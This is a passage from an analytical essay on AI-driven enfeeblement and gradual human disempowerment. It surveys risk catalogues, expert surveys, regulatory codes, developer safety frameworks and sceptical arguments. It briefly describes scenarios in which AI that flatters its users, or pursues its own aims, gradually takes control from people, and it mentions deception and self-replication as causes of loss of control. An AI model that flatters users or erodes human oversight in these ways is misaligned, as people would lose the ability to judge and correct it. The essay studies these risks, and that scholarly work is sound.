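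Several critics asked for a concrete story in which every step was believable, and Davidson wrote one himself. In it, some twenty AI developers and several rival blocs of countries compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over control. Eventually more than 99 per cent of what AI systems produce serves the systems' own aims. Davidson found the story coherent but unlikely. It depends on AI that is misaligned but doesn't actively seek power. He doubted that this halfway state would last, as Carl Shulman had years earlier in the comments on Christiano's post, because people could use fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI.

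### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticised Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios from a sociological standpoint. He argues that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it, even though people notice what is happening to them, decide what it means and organise. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 for rules on AI. AI may next displace highly skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise than the weavers were.

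Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results. Fear of advanced AI could even provoke what he calls a "social singularity", an upheaval that comes before the technology arrives and changes its course.

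Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect AI surveillance and policing to predict unrest and shut it down. They assume that resistance comes late, after the state has these systems. They also warn that countries that hold back on AI may fall behind those that don't, so the strongest economies could end up in the places where people have the least power. That is possible, but they are assuming that economic rivalry outweighs everything else that makes countries different.

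The argument about leverage suggests that organised workers are strongest early on, when the harm is still small and hard to prove. The writers' strike put pressure on studios because studios needed writers, and a strike would lose that power once nobody needed the strikers. Davidson thinks people should wait and respond to the problem as it develops, with better information and help from AI, but they would also lose leverage while they waited. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), as its title indicates, counts short-sighted policy among the causes.

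Jedlička concedes that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His history gives good reason to doubt that people's influence would decline smoothly, but it leaves open whether conflict would restore it.

### Models and measurements since 2025

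Follow-up work has tried to define the loss of influence more precisely. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI system. It uses the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, which compares what someone does with what she would otherwise have done. It also tracks a less visible loss, in which she can guarantee less for herself regardless of what the adviser does. The model leaves out the power to change what people want, which is usually marked by an absence of complaints. This omission matters for Kulveit's argument about culture, which is mostly about such changes.

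*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture, with separate scores for production, selection, participation and diversity. The selection score is the proportion of decisions about what to show people that a human meaningfully oversees, weighted by each channel's audience. If editors oversaw every decision on a channel with 10% of the audience and none on a channel with the other 90%, the score would be 0.1. Oversight counts as meaningful only if the overseers have authority to overrule the algorithm and do so more often than a set minimum. This requirement would expose rubber-stamping, but editors could meet the minimum by overruling good recommendations. The diversity score reaches its maximum when AI-generated culture is at least as varied as the human baseline, so a culture made entirely by machines could get the maximum score.

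*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, connects disempowerment in particular situations with the long-term scenario. It argues that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If a team's output no longer reflects its human members' values but is still better than what people produce on their own, important work will drift away from what people value. Following an AI system's advice does not by itself count as disempowerment in this sense. The drift could start while the team's human members were still being paid, and it would not show up in labour's share of GDP, the figure with which Kulveit and colleagues begin.

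## Overreliance and loss of agency in general lists of AI risks

Companies and regulators managing AI risks usually start from a list of risks rather than a theory such as gradual disempowerment. The list may range from biased hiring software to bioweapons, so each risk gets a short entry. Enfeeblement tends to appear under another name, such as overreliance, loss of agency or loss of autonomy, and the name affects who looks for the problem and what they measure.

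### How the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks

Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland compiled the most comprehensive of these catalogues, *The AI risk repository*, from other documents that classify AI risks in general. Their original search found 17,288 different records, which they narrowed to 43 documents with help from machine learning. Experts' suggestions have since raised the number to 74. The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping as close as possible to the original wording.

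To sort the risks, they took an existing taxonomy, tried to fit the risks into it, and changed it wherever they didn't fit. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which already had a category for harms from human-computer interaction. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Enfeeblement therefore sits in a category that was first meant for harms to people using language models. That domain has two parts:

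- Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) covers people who trust AI systems too much, treat them as human, or become emotionally or materially dependent on them. One example is a person in a mental health crisis who turns to a chatbot for therapy and receives destructive advice.
- Loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2) covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, or whose control over their lives AI systems reduce. They may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

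Subdomain 5.2 combines enfeeblement and disempowerment, although a person can suffer either without the other. It also refers to feeling disempowered, which is different from losing influence. Forster's characters in "The Machine Stops" are mostly content until the Machine fails, so a survey of their feelings would have revealed little of what they had lost. The repository's longer description extends beyond individuals to organisations that hand control to AI to stay competitive.

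In the latest version, published in March 2026, 33 per cent of the documents mention a risk in 5.1 and 34 per cent mention one in 5.2. Risks in 5.1 make up 4 per cent of all the risks listed, and those in 5.2 make up 3 per cent. Since 52 per cent of the documents mention a risk in the domain, about 15 per cent (33 + 34 − 52) mention both kinds. By comparison, 63 per cent mention unfair discrimination. These figures measure how often documents mention a risk, and Slattery and colleagues did not try to record how likely or severe each risk is.

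The figures also depend on the rules for including and sorting documents. The team left out documents about a single kind of risk, and neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor Russell's *Human Compatible* is among the 74. The team filed each risk only under the subdomain that fitted it best. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper, which lists enfeeblement as a separate hazard, therefore has an entry in 5.2. The 2023 *Overview* by Hendrycks and colleagues has no entry in either subdomain, probably because it discusses enfeeblement under the AI race, which belongs with competitive dynamics (6.4). Someone who searched the repository for loss of agency would therefore miss the *Overview*'s warning about it, which is one of the strongest.

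### One process under four headings

Suppose an insurer automates its claims department because a rival has. It dismisses most of its assessors, and the rest approve whatever the system recommends. Ten years later, nobody at the firm can assess a claim unaided. In the repository's terms, the pressure from the rival falls under competitive dynamics (6.4), the dismissals under employment (6.2), the uncritical approvals under overreliance (5.1), and the lost ability under loss of agency (5.2).

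Four managers could each take charge of one of these risks and reasonably judge it tolerable. The rivalry keeps prices down, the dismissed assessors receive fair redundancy pay, the system is usually right, and the firm hardly needs human assessors anyway. But the risks are connected in ways that no entry covers. The dismissals removed the people who might have caught the system's mistakes, and the remaining assessors fell out of practice because they habitually approved everything.

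The repository also classifies risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was expected, and whether it occurred before or after the system went into use. The insurer's case is hard to attribute to either a human or the AI system, because managers chose to automate, the system did what they bought it for, and the staff stopped checking. An "other" category covers such interactions and cases where the cause is unclear, and it holds 21 per cent of the risks classified by cause. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that existing lists seldom explain how these interactions work.

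### How experts rank the categories

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate the repository's 24 subdomains. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought its effects would be over the next five years.

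Overreliance ranked twentieth of 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all the participants chose the three risks that worried them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may overrate vivid risks outside their own field, or that they may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The scale makes the second explanation plausible. It covers ten kinds of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, financial loss, toxic content, discrimination, and harm to rights, democracy and privacy. It does not cover loss of knowledge or skill. If a country's engineers forgot how to run the power grid without AI, the scale might show no harm until the power failed. Saeri and colleagues concede that raters may find it easier to place a security disaster on the scale than a gradual social change. Five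 years is also a short time for this problem to appear. Many people who entered medical school in 2025 will still be in training in 2030, so a decline in the skill of new specialists would barely have begun to show.

Participants' comments on subdomain 5.1 suggest that they were not all rating the same thing. One estimated the cost of overreliance case by case, noting that a lawyer who files a brief containing invented material could easily lose $10,000. Another described a silent, self-reinforcing erosion of judgement that would be extremely hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. An average that combines individual financial losses with a society-wide decline in judgement is hard to interpret.

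One participant put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10 per cent if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at 5 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective measures. The participant cited gradual disempowerment as a reason and thought users were primarily responsible for prevention. Another held developers primarily responsible, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. A third expected the problem to be neglected until 2030, even though the best opportunities to avoid the worst outcomes might come before then.

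The panel as a whole gave each of the 24 risks, including overreliance, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical measures in place. The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (less than a thousandth of the world's annual output) or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy. This is much lower than the threshold for an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

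### Enfeeblement as a single entry

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, borrows several of the repository's descriptions, including the person who seeks therapy from a chatbot, but groups them all under the heading "Enfeeblement" and connects them. In its account, people trust AI too much, and emotional attachment makes them easier to manipulate. They then lose skills through disuse, including the ability to recognise bad advice, and withdraw from one another to spend time with machines. Meanwhile, organisations automate their own decisions.

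The last step covers people harmed by others' dependence on AI, whom an account of individual users would leave out. When a bank or hospital automates a decision, its customers or patients lose the employee who might have used judgement on their behalf. In the insurance example, a policyholder who has never used AI would find nobody at the firm able to reconsider a rejected claim.

Grey and Segerie think that society could pass a point where reversal is "practically impossible". They don't say whether this would make enfeeblement existential or only catastrophic, which in their terms means affecting roughly a tenth of humanity but allowing eventual recovery. Their wording suggests existential. To show that skills fade, they rely on the comparison with satellite navigation, which they say has weakened people's spatial reasoning, but this is little evidence that a society could not relearn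 what it had forgotten.

Even they discuss part of the subject outside the section headed "Enfeeblement". In a separate note they describe "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but AI does every meaningful activity better than they can. This overlaps with the loss of will that Rousse puts at the centre of enfeeblement. The "Enfeeblement" section itself covers skill and judgement at length but includes little about whether people still want to use them.

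### Official reports, standards and codes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes "risks to human autonomy" among its systemic risks. Using AI may affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Slattery's team found nothing in the 2025 edition to classify as overreliance or loss of agency, so the subject has become more prominent.

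The 2026 report puts loss of control in a different part, among malfunctions. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and adds that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it. The loss in this definition is close to permanent, while the summary of risks to autonomy does not mention permanence. Classing loss of control as a malfunction makes sense if control is lost because a system becomes too powerful. It fits less well if people can't regain control because they have forgotten how to do the work themselves, since nothing would have malfunctioned.

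The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI in 2024. One of the twelve risks it lists is "human-AI configuration", which covers treating AI as human, emotional entanglement, overreliance, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It also includes the opposite mistake, an unjustified reluctance to use AI. NIST thus treats the problem mainly as how much to trust AI. This is useful to a hospital choosing diagnostic software, but a doctor who trusts excellent software exactly as much as it deserves could still lose the ability to make a diagnosis without it.

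The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must always assess four systemic risks, which do not include enfeeblement: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes it gives are features of the AI, such as deception and self-replication, although the definition, read literally, could also cover people who had become too incompetent to control a model. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, so one could choose to add enfeeblement and would then have to decide how much of that risk was acceptable.

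| Source | Term used | Unit of analysis | Severity assigned | Mitigation named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI risk repository* | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | Mainly the user, with some mention of organisations and society | None | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | The same two terms | Total harm over five years | Overreliance 20th of 24; at least a 5% chance of catastrophe for each, even with mitigation | Unspecified practical, cost-effective measures |
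| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Enfeeblement | User, institution and civilisation | Possibly irreversible in practice | None in the section on enfeeblement |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Risks to human autonomy | Mainly the user | Systemic, with no rank | None in the summary |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Human-AI configuration | User and organisation | None | Testing with users and monitoring |
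| EU code of practice | No term of its own; loss of control is closest | The model and its effects on society | Not one of the four named systemic risks | None specific to enfeeblement |

The table shows a trade-off between breadth and practical guidance. NIST describes the problem narrowly and suggests a response, while Grey and Segerie describe a danger to civilisation and suggest no remedy in that section. Among general surveys of AI risk, the *Overview* by Hendrycks and colleagues most clearly calls the outcome existential. The Delphi panel gave it some chance of being catastrophic, but by a much weaker standard. The repository and NIST assign no severity. The frequency of overreliance in these lists is therefore not evidence that experts agree on an existential danger.

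### What user-level categories can measure

A narrow category is useful because researchers can test it by giving people a mixture of good and bad advice from an AI system and counting how often they follow the bad advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses "overreliance" for single misjudgements of this kind and "overdependence" for a lasting pattern in which people let a system replace their own judgement and learning. Most earlier research concerned tasks with clear standards for judging the answers. But people also ask language models for help with essays and personal problems, where bad advice is harder to identify, so even overreliance becomes difficult to measure.

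Counting mistakes can also give a false sense of progress. Suppose the insurer's system handles 1,000 claims a year and gets 100 wrong. The assessor catches 40 of these errors, so 60 get through. Five years later, a better system makes only 10 errors, but she catches just one, so 9 get through. Bad decisions have fallen by 85 per cent, but the share of errors she catches has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent.

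| | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the system | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught by the assessor | 40 | 1 |
| Errors that get through | 60 | 9 |

The firm's incident reports would show a success. It might even be reasonable for the assessor to trust a system that is right 99 per cent of the time. She would then no longer be overreliant, in the sense of trusting the system more than its reliability warrants. As AI improves, overreliance in this sense can therefore shrink while enfeeblement grows. To help tell the two apart, the firm could test her on a set of old claims with the system switched off and compare her results with those from five years earlier.

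Few large companies publicly mention either problem. A companion study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies for the repository's 24 risks. Forty-one companies acknowledged discrimination, but only six acknowledged overreliance and only four, all in the information sector, acknowledged loss of agency. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it publicly, and the sample left out several leading AI developers that were not listed at the time. Still, a hospital or bank that buys an AI system cannot count on such documents to describe how the system could affect its staff.

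### Developers' safety thresholds

Leading AI developers have safety frameworks that list the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy focuses on weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation. None of these versions sets a threshold for users' loss of skill or agency. Harmful manipulation is the closest category, but people could still become unable to manage without an assistant that never manipulated them.

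The omission is partly due to how the frameworks work. Developers test a model's capabilities, often before release, to see whether it could help someone make a weapon, for example. They can't test in the same way whether a profession will lose its skills, because that depends on how people use the model for years afterwards. Two hospitals could buy the same diagnostic system, but doctors might lose their skills only at the one that stopped training them to work without it.

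A threshold for enfeeblement would therefore have to refer to people as well as models. For instance, a developer could promise to investigate if regular users' unaided scores on a professional test fell by a tenth within two years. It would need to test a similar group of non-users, since scores might fall for other reasons, such as cuts to training. It would also have to decide in advance what to do if the model was the cause, because withdrawing a system from people who can no longer work without it could also do harm.

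## The case against ranking enfeeblement among catastrophic risks

AI developers may have good reason to leave enfeeblement out of their safety thresholds. It might not happen on a large scale, might do little harm, might come slowly enough for people to correct it, or might matter less than other dangers. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has written directly about loss of skill. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Robin Hanson argue about AI's wider effects or about controlling it, so a sceptic about enfeeblement can use their reasoning but can't cite them as sharing the conclusion.

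### Skill that moves elsewhere

Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, accepts that people lose some skills to AI but thinks most such losses are benign in the long run. Sailors who adopted the sextant stopped reading the stars in detail, and satellite navigation later made the sextant unnecessary, but navigation kept improving. People often put the time they save into harder work. When spreadsheets began adding up columns, accountants turned to tax strategy and risk analysis. A 2024 study of programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, found that they spent less time writing code and more time assessing it.

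Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pattern to continue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do and monitoring the results. They think market forces will drive this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. If they are right, companies will keep paying for much of the competence that enfeeblement would destroy.

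Evidence from late 2026 partly supports the prediction. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. But Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Spreadsheets did not take over the tax strategy work that accountants moved into, but AI is already doing some of the directing. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that AI models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Results on two kinds of task do not refute the prediction, but relying on it to rule out enfeeblement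 is a considerable risk.

Even if supervision remains human work, people have to learn how to do it. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert, the AI orchestrator, who judges work she may not be able to do herself. They warn that AI seems to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people have traditionally developed that judgement. Experienced staff could therefore move into supervision while no junior staff learn enough to succeed them.

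People might also carry some losses into their new work. In randomised experiments with 1,222 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that AI help improved performance at first, but that performance dropped sharply once the help was gone. People also became less persistent, and supervisors need persistence as much as programmers do. The researchers warn that such effects might accumulate with daily use, but they did not show this.

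### Chess and Go

Chess shows that people may keep practising a skill long after machines have surpassed them at it. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts the chess program Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. If human and computer ratings were directly comparable, a player 800 points weaker would expect to score about one point in a hundred games. Yet Chess.com's *The Board Report* (2026) counts an average of 9.7 million daily users in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 18 per cent more than a year earlier.

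Professional Go players made significantly better decisions, and tried new moves more often, after AI surpassed them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found this by using an AI program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals don't consult AI during serious games, so this is evidence of greater unaided ability. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found no improvement among professionals whose military service kept them from learning with AI programs, which suggests that access to the programs caused the others' improvement.

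A more recent study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), is harder to interpret. It measured "strategic tension", or how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. Professional games have had more of it since the program AlphaGo beat a top player in 2016, and the researchers suggest that AI taught people to manage more complicated positions. However, the increase began around 2008. High tension is also not in itself a sign of skill, because beginners produce more of it than masters do, and random moves produce more still for most of the game.

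These games are good evidence that people do not give up an activity just because machines are better at it. They are much weaker evidence about work, where no rule forbids the machine's help. A patient wants a correct diagnosis and has no reason to care whether the doctor used a machine to reach it.

### When the specialist is not human

Almost everyone already depends on things they could not make. Appiah's example is a pencil, which no single person knows how to make because it takes the skills of foresters, miners, chemists and many others. Similarly, a patient who takes an antibiotic usually can't manufacture it or test whether it works. Appiah concludes that a reserve skill often only has to exist somewhere in the system. When the US Naval Academy became worried about GPS jamming, it resumed teaching basic celestial navigation, because a few competent navigators might be enough to guide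 a fleet.

Dependence can be worthwhile even when it makes people measurably worse at working without AI. Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. Their detection rate for precancerous lesions without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Appiah compares this with pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20 per cent. As an illustration, if both results applied to one hospital, detection would be about 34 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. Patients would be better off overall unless the AI was unavailable for nearly half of all procedures.

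That calculation leaves out doctors who have yet to train. Because human specialists retire, a society that wants pharmacists has to keep teaching pharmacy. AI systems don't retire, so a hospital that relied on them could stop training people and notice no difference for years. An advantage is that the knowledge would not die with its last human expert, as it does in Forster's "The Machine Stops". But if only the machines had the skill, nobody could take over when they failed.

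A second opinion may also be less useful when it comes from another copy of the same AI model. If five doctors each misread 10 per cent of scans and their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 100,000 scans. Five copies of a model with the same error rate may all make the same mistakes, so they could all be wrong on one scan in ten. Doctors share some blind spots too, and a hospital could consult models from different companies. But it would have to check how often those models make the same mistakes, which requires someone who knows the right answer.

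Reliance on human specialists also leaves everyone with something to be good at. A pharmacist and an electrician each stay competent in one field and depend on the other's skills, so each has a reason to deal fairly with the other. An AI system could be the specialist in both fields, and could also advise people on which specialist to trust. Appiah argues that knowledge has largely become the ability to find, interpret and combine what others know, so handing that ability over to AI would be a more serious loss than forgetting how to use a sextant. He worries most about "constitutive" de-skilling, the erosion of capacities such as judgement, imagination and empathy.

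*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) draws a similar distinction, based on debates about the aims of education. It treats a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator as harmless, but not a language model that chooses whom someone should date or writes a student's first academic essay. Someone who has already written fifty essays loses less by delegating the next one. The comparison with pencils and medicine therefore shows that dependence can be harmless, but whether it is harmless has to be argued separately for each skill.

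### Good lives without necessary work

Some of the alarm about enfeeblement comes from the belief that people need to be needed. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines that humanity develops superintelligence safely, governs it well and shares in great wealth. Human labour becomes obsolete, and people no longer have to make an effort for practical reasons, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". He regards job loss as a relatively superficial problem that a culture of leisure could solve. He takes a deeper redundancy more seriously, in which AI could do better even the things people do for personal enrichment. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) also raises this possibility.

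A world in which nobody needs human skill would not have to be a catastrophe if people could live well in it. Bostrom imagines technology that can reshape human nature. Such technology might restore a lost ability, which would undermine the claim that enfeeblement is permanent. It might equally remove people's wish to regain the ability.

But being unneeded is different from being incapable, so someone could welcome a life without necessary work and still object to one without competence. *Deep Utopia* also starts after the transition has gone well, so it cannot reassure anyone who fears that people will become too dependent to govern that transition. One reviewer quoted in Hanson's *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that the book surveys possible answers about meaning and purpose when it should make specific predictions. The book gives a sceptic grounds to say that such a future could be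 good, but not that it probably would be.

### Slow, visible and correctable

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Factories had electricity for nearly forty years before it greatly raised their productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that Derek Thompson accepts this part of their case, although he disagrees with them about AI's dangers. Thompson points to US unemployment below 5 per cent and to rising employment and pay in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

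*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. A student who uses AI to write an essay does not have to wait either. People can stop practising skills long before their employers reorganise, so employment figures are a poor guide to how quickly those skills are fading.

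Hanson makes a different argument for waiting. In his 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, he objected to Russell's call to rebuild AI around human preferences because he thought nobody knew enough about future systems to say which problems would be the most serious. He compared Russell's warning to one about nuclear weapons in 1500, "way too early to do much useful". People usually fix specific failures once they have a concrete idea of how a system will work, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. Hanson was discussing control, but his reasoning also applies to enfeeblement. By his own test, the time to wait has partly passed, because researchers can now watch students and doctors use these systems. His advice remains sensible for institutions that nobody can yet describe, such as schools in a world where machines do nearly all the work.

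It is less certain that people would notice the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually blame the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. The harm from recommendation algorithms is much harder to attribute, researchers still disagree about it, and regulators have been slow to act. Loss of skill looks more like the social media case, because a graduate who reasons badly might have done so without AI.

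People may also notice that they rely too much on AI and continue anyway. Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026) describes an experiment by Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues in which 216 chess club members trained at home for 12 weeks. The training app alerted everyone to critical positions, and one group could also ask it to reveal a move (Poulidis, *Research platform overview*). That group improved by 30 per cent and the other by 64 per cent (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*). INSEAD Knowledge reports that the learners with help on demand knew they relied on it too much but used it more and more. Both groups improved, so this was slower learning rather than a decline. Still, awareness alone did not change the behaviour of these volunteers, who were practising a game they had chosen.

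Correction would then depend on institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" from the writings of Steven Pinker and others. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the whole economy, let it have dangerous weapons and fail to switch it off, and they could intervene at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints, and that competing developers may not cooperate at the earliest one.

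Their paper defines existential risk as extinction and does not discuss enfeeblement, where the argument works differently. Enfeeblement involves no hostile intelligence that has to be outwitted, which helps the sceptic, but it comes from millions of small decisions to delegate, none of which looks like a checkpoint. The people at each checkpoint must also be able to judge what they see. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether a society whose understanding has already declined could recognise the problem and coordinate a response. The Naval Academy could revive celestial navigation because people still remembered it and the navy saw why it mattered. A correction two generations later may have neither advantage.

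### Other dangers first

Someone who accepts that enfeeblement is real may still think it deserves less attention than misuse or a sudden loss of control. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people before governments organised a response. Swoboda and colleagues note that if a superintelligent AI threatened humanity, people would probably have only one chance to respond correctly. Enfeeblement would allow years of trial and error. A safety researcher with one year to spend might therefore reasonably spend it on a danger that allows no second attempt. More capable AI strengthens this case because it can do more damage quickly. ARCHES places enfeeblement in its second tier, which fits this view, although Critch and Krueger based their tiers on causal distance, not importance.

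Sceptics of sudden AI takeover don't all rank the dangers this way. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, gradual harms to society matter far more than catastrophic ones. They consider harms such as inequality, job losses, concentration of power and democratic backsliding unlikely to be existential but "extremely serious". They don't list loss of skill, but it would fit. Their 2026 follow-up concentrates on misuse and calls for more resilience in hospitals, schools and power grids. It describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets selected organisations use a powerful hacking model to secure their software, as important but insufficient on its own. Such resilience requires people who can keep a hospital running during a cyberattack, unless AI can do it for them.

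This suggests the best reply to the argument from priority. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous AI malfunction in some period, and that competent operators would stop eight out of ten of them. The chance of disaster is then 2 per cent. If the operators lose some skill and stop only six out of ten, it rises to 4 per cent. Enfeeblement has doubled the risk, but a list of immediate causes would show only the malfunction. The reply loses its force if automatic safeguards stop malfunctions more reliably than people do.

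Sceptics might also use the "Argument from Human Frailty", which Swoboda and colleagues examine. It holds that AI becomes dangerous only in combination with human limitations such as recklessness, bias and ignorance, so society should work on those and spend little on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues answer that both kinds of work may be necessary. Applied to enfeeblement, the argument weakens the sceptics' case, because anyone who thinks human weakness is the real source of danger has a strong reason to worry about a technology that might increase it.

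The "Distraction Argument" discussed by Swoboda and colleagues holds that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present harms. It also gives a sceptic weak support. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this diversion, since politicians kept acting on deepfakes and bias while the debate about extinction grew. In any case, reduced learning among students today is a present harm, so the argument counts against speculation about helpless descendants but supports research on current users.

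### Which objections survive

The arguments that enfeeblement is improbable succeed against the idea that people will lose their abilities in every field. The examples of chess and Go make that unlikely, at least for abilities that people enjoy and that rules protect. The claim that work will always supply new skills to replace the old ones is much weaker, because AI has begun to do the new work too. The slow adoption of AI is a good reason to doubt its effects on employment, but this reasoning applies poorly to learning.

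The sceptics are right that most lost skills would not matter much, and that a life without necessary work could be good. They have not shown that society could safely lose its last human experts in a critical field. But those who call enfeeblement an existential catastrophe have more to prove, since they must show that people could never recover. Technology that can teach, or even alter, the human mind makes that harder to show.

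The objection to prioritizing enfeeblement is the strongest of the three when the choice is how to use scarce specialists. An expert on biological weapons or AI deception should probably not switch to studying deskilling. But the objection is not a reason for a medical school or an electricity company to wait, because their staff would not otherwise be working on bioweapons, and preserving a skill may be easier than rebuilding it. The objection also depends on enfeeblement being separate from the other dangers and competing with them, which is wrong wherever people still have to detect or stop those dangers.

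## Would enfeeblement threaten people whose AI is perfectly aligned?

Russell, Critch and Krueger, and Hendrycks and Mazeika all think AI could enfeeble people while doing what they want. Russell considers the reply that well-designed AI would prevent this, since hardly anyone wants to become helpless. Whether that reply works depends on what the AI is aligned with.

### Requests, considered preferences, welfare and society

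*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists several things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were better informed, her interests, or moral values. For enfeeblement, the first three can be grouped together as requests, because they all depend on the person as she is now. If she wants a letter written, an assistant aligned with any of them will write it.

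A user's requests can conflict with her considered preferences and with her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, whether or not she wants what would improve it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also discusses whether an assistant should consider only its user or also the goals and well-being of everyone it affects. So an AI system could also be aligned with society as a whole.

Gabriel also distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims for the best scheme. He writes that AI could be safe and reliable but still far from what people truly desire. An assistant that met only the minimalist standard could therefore still enfeeble its users.

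### A skill that only its owner needs

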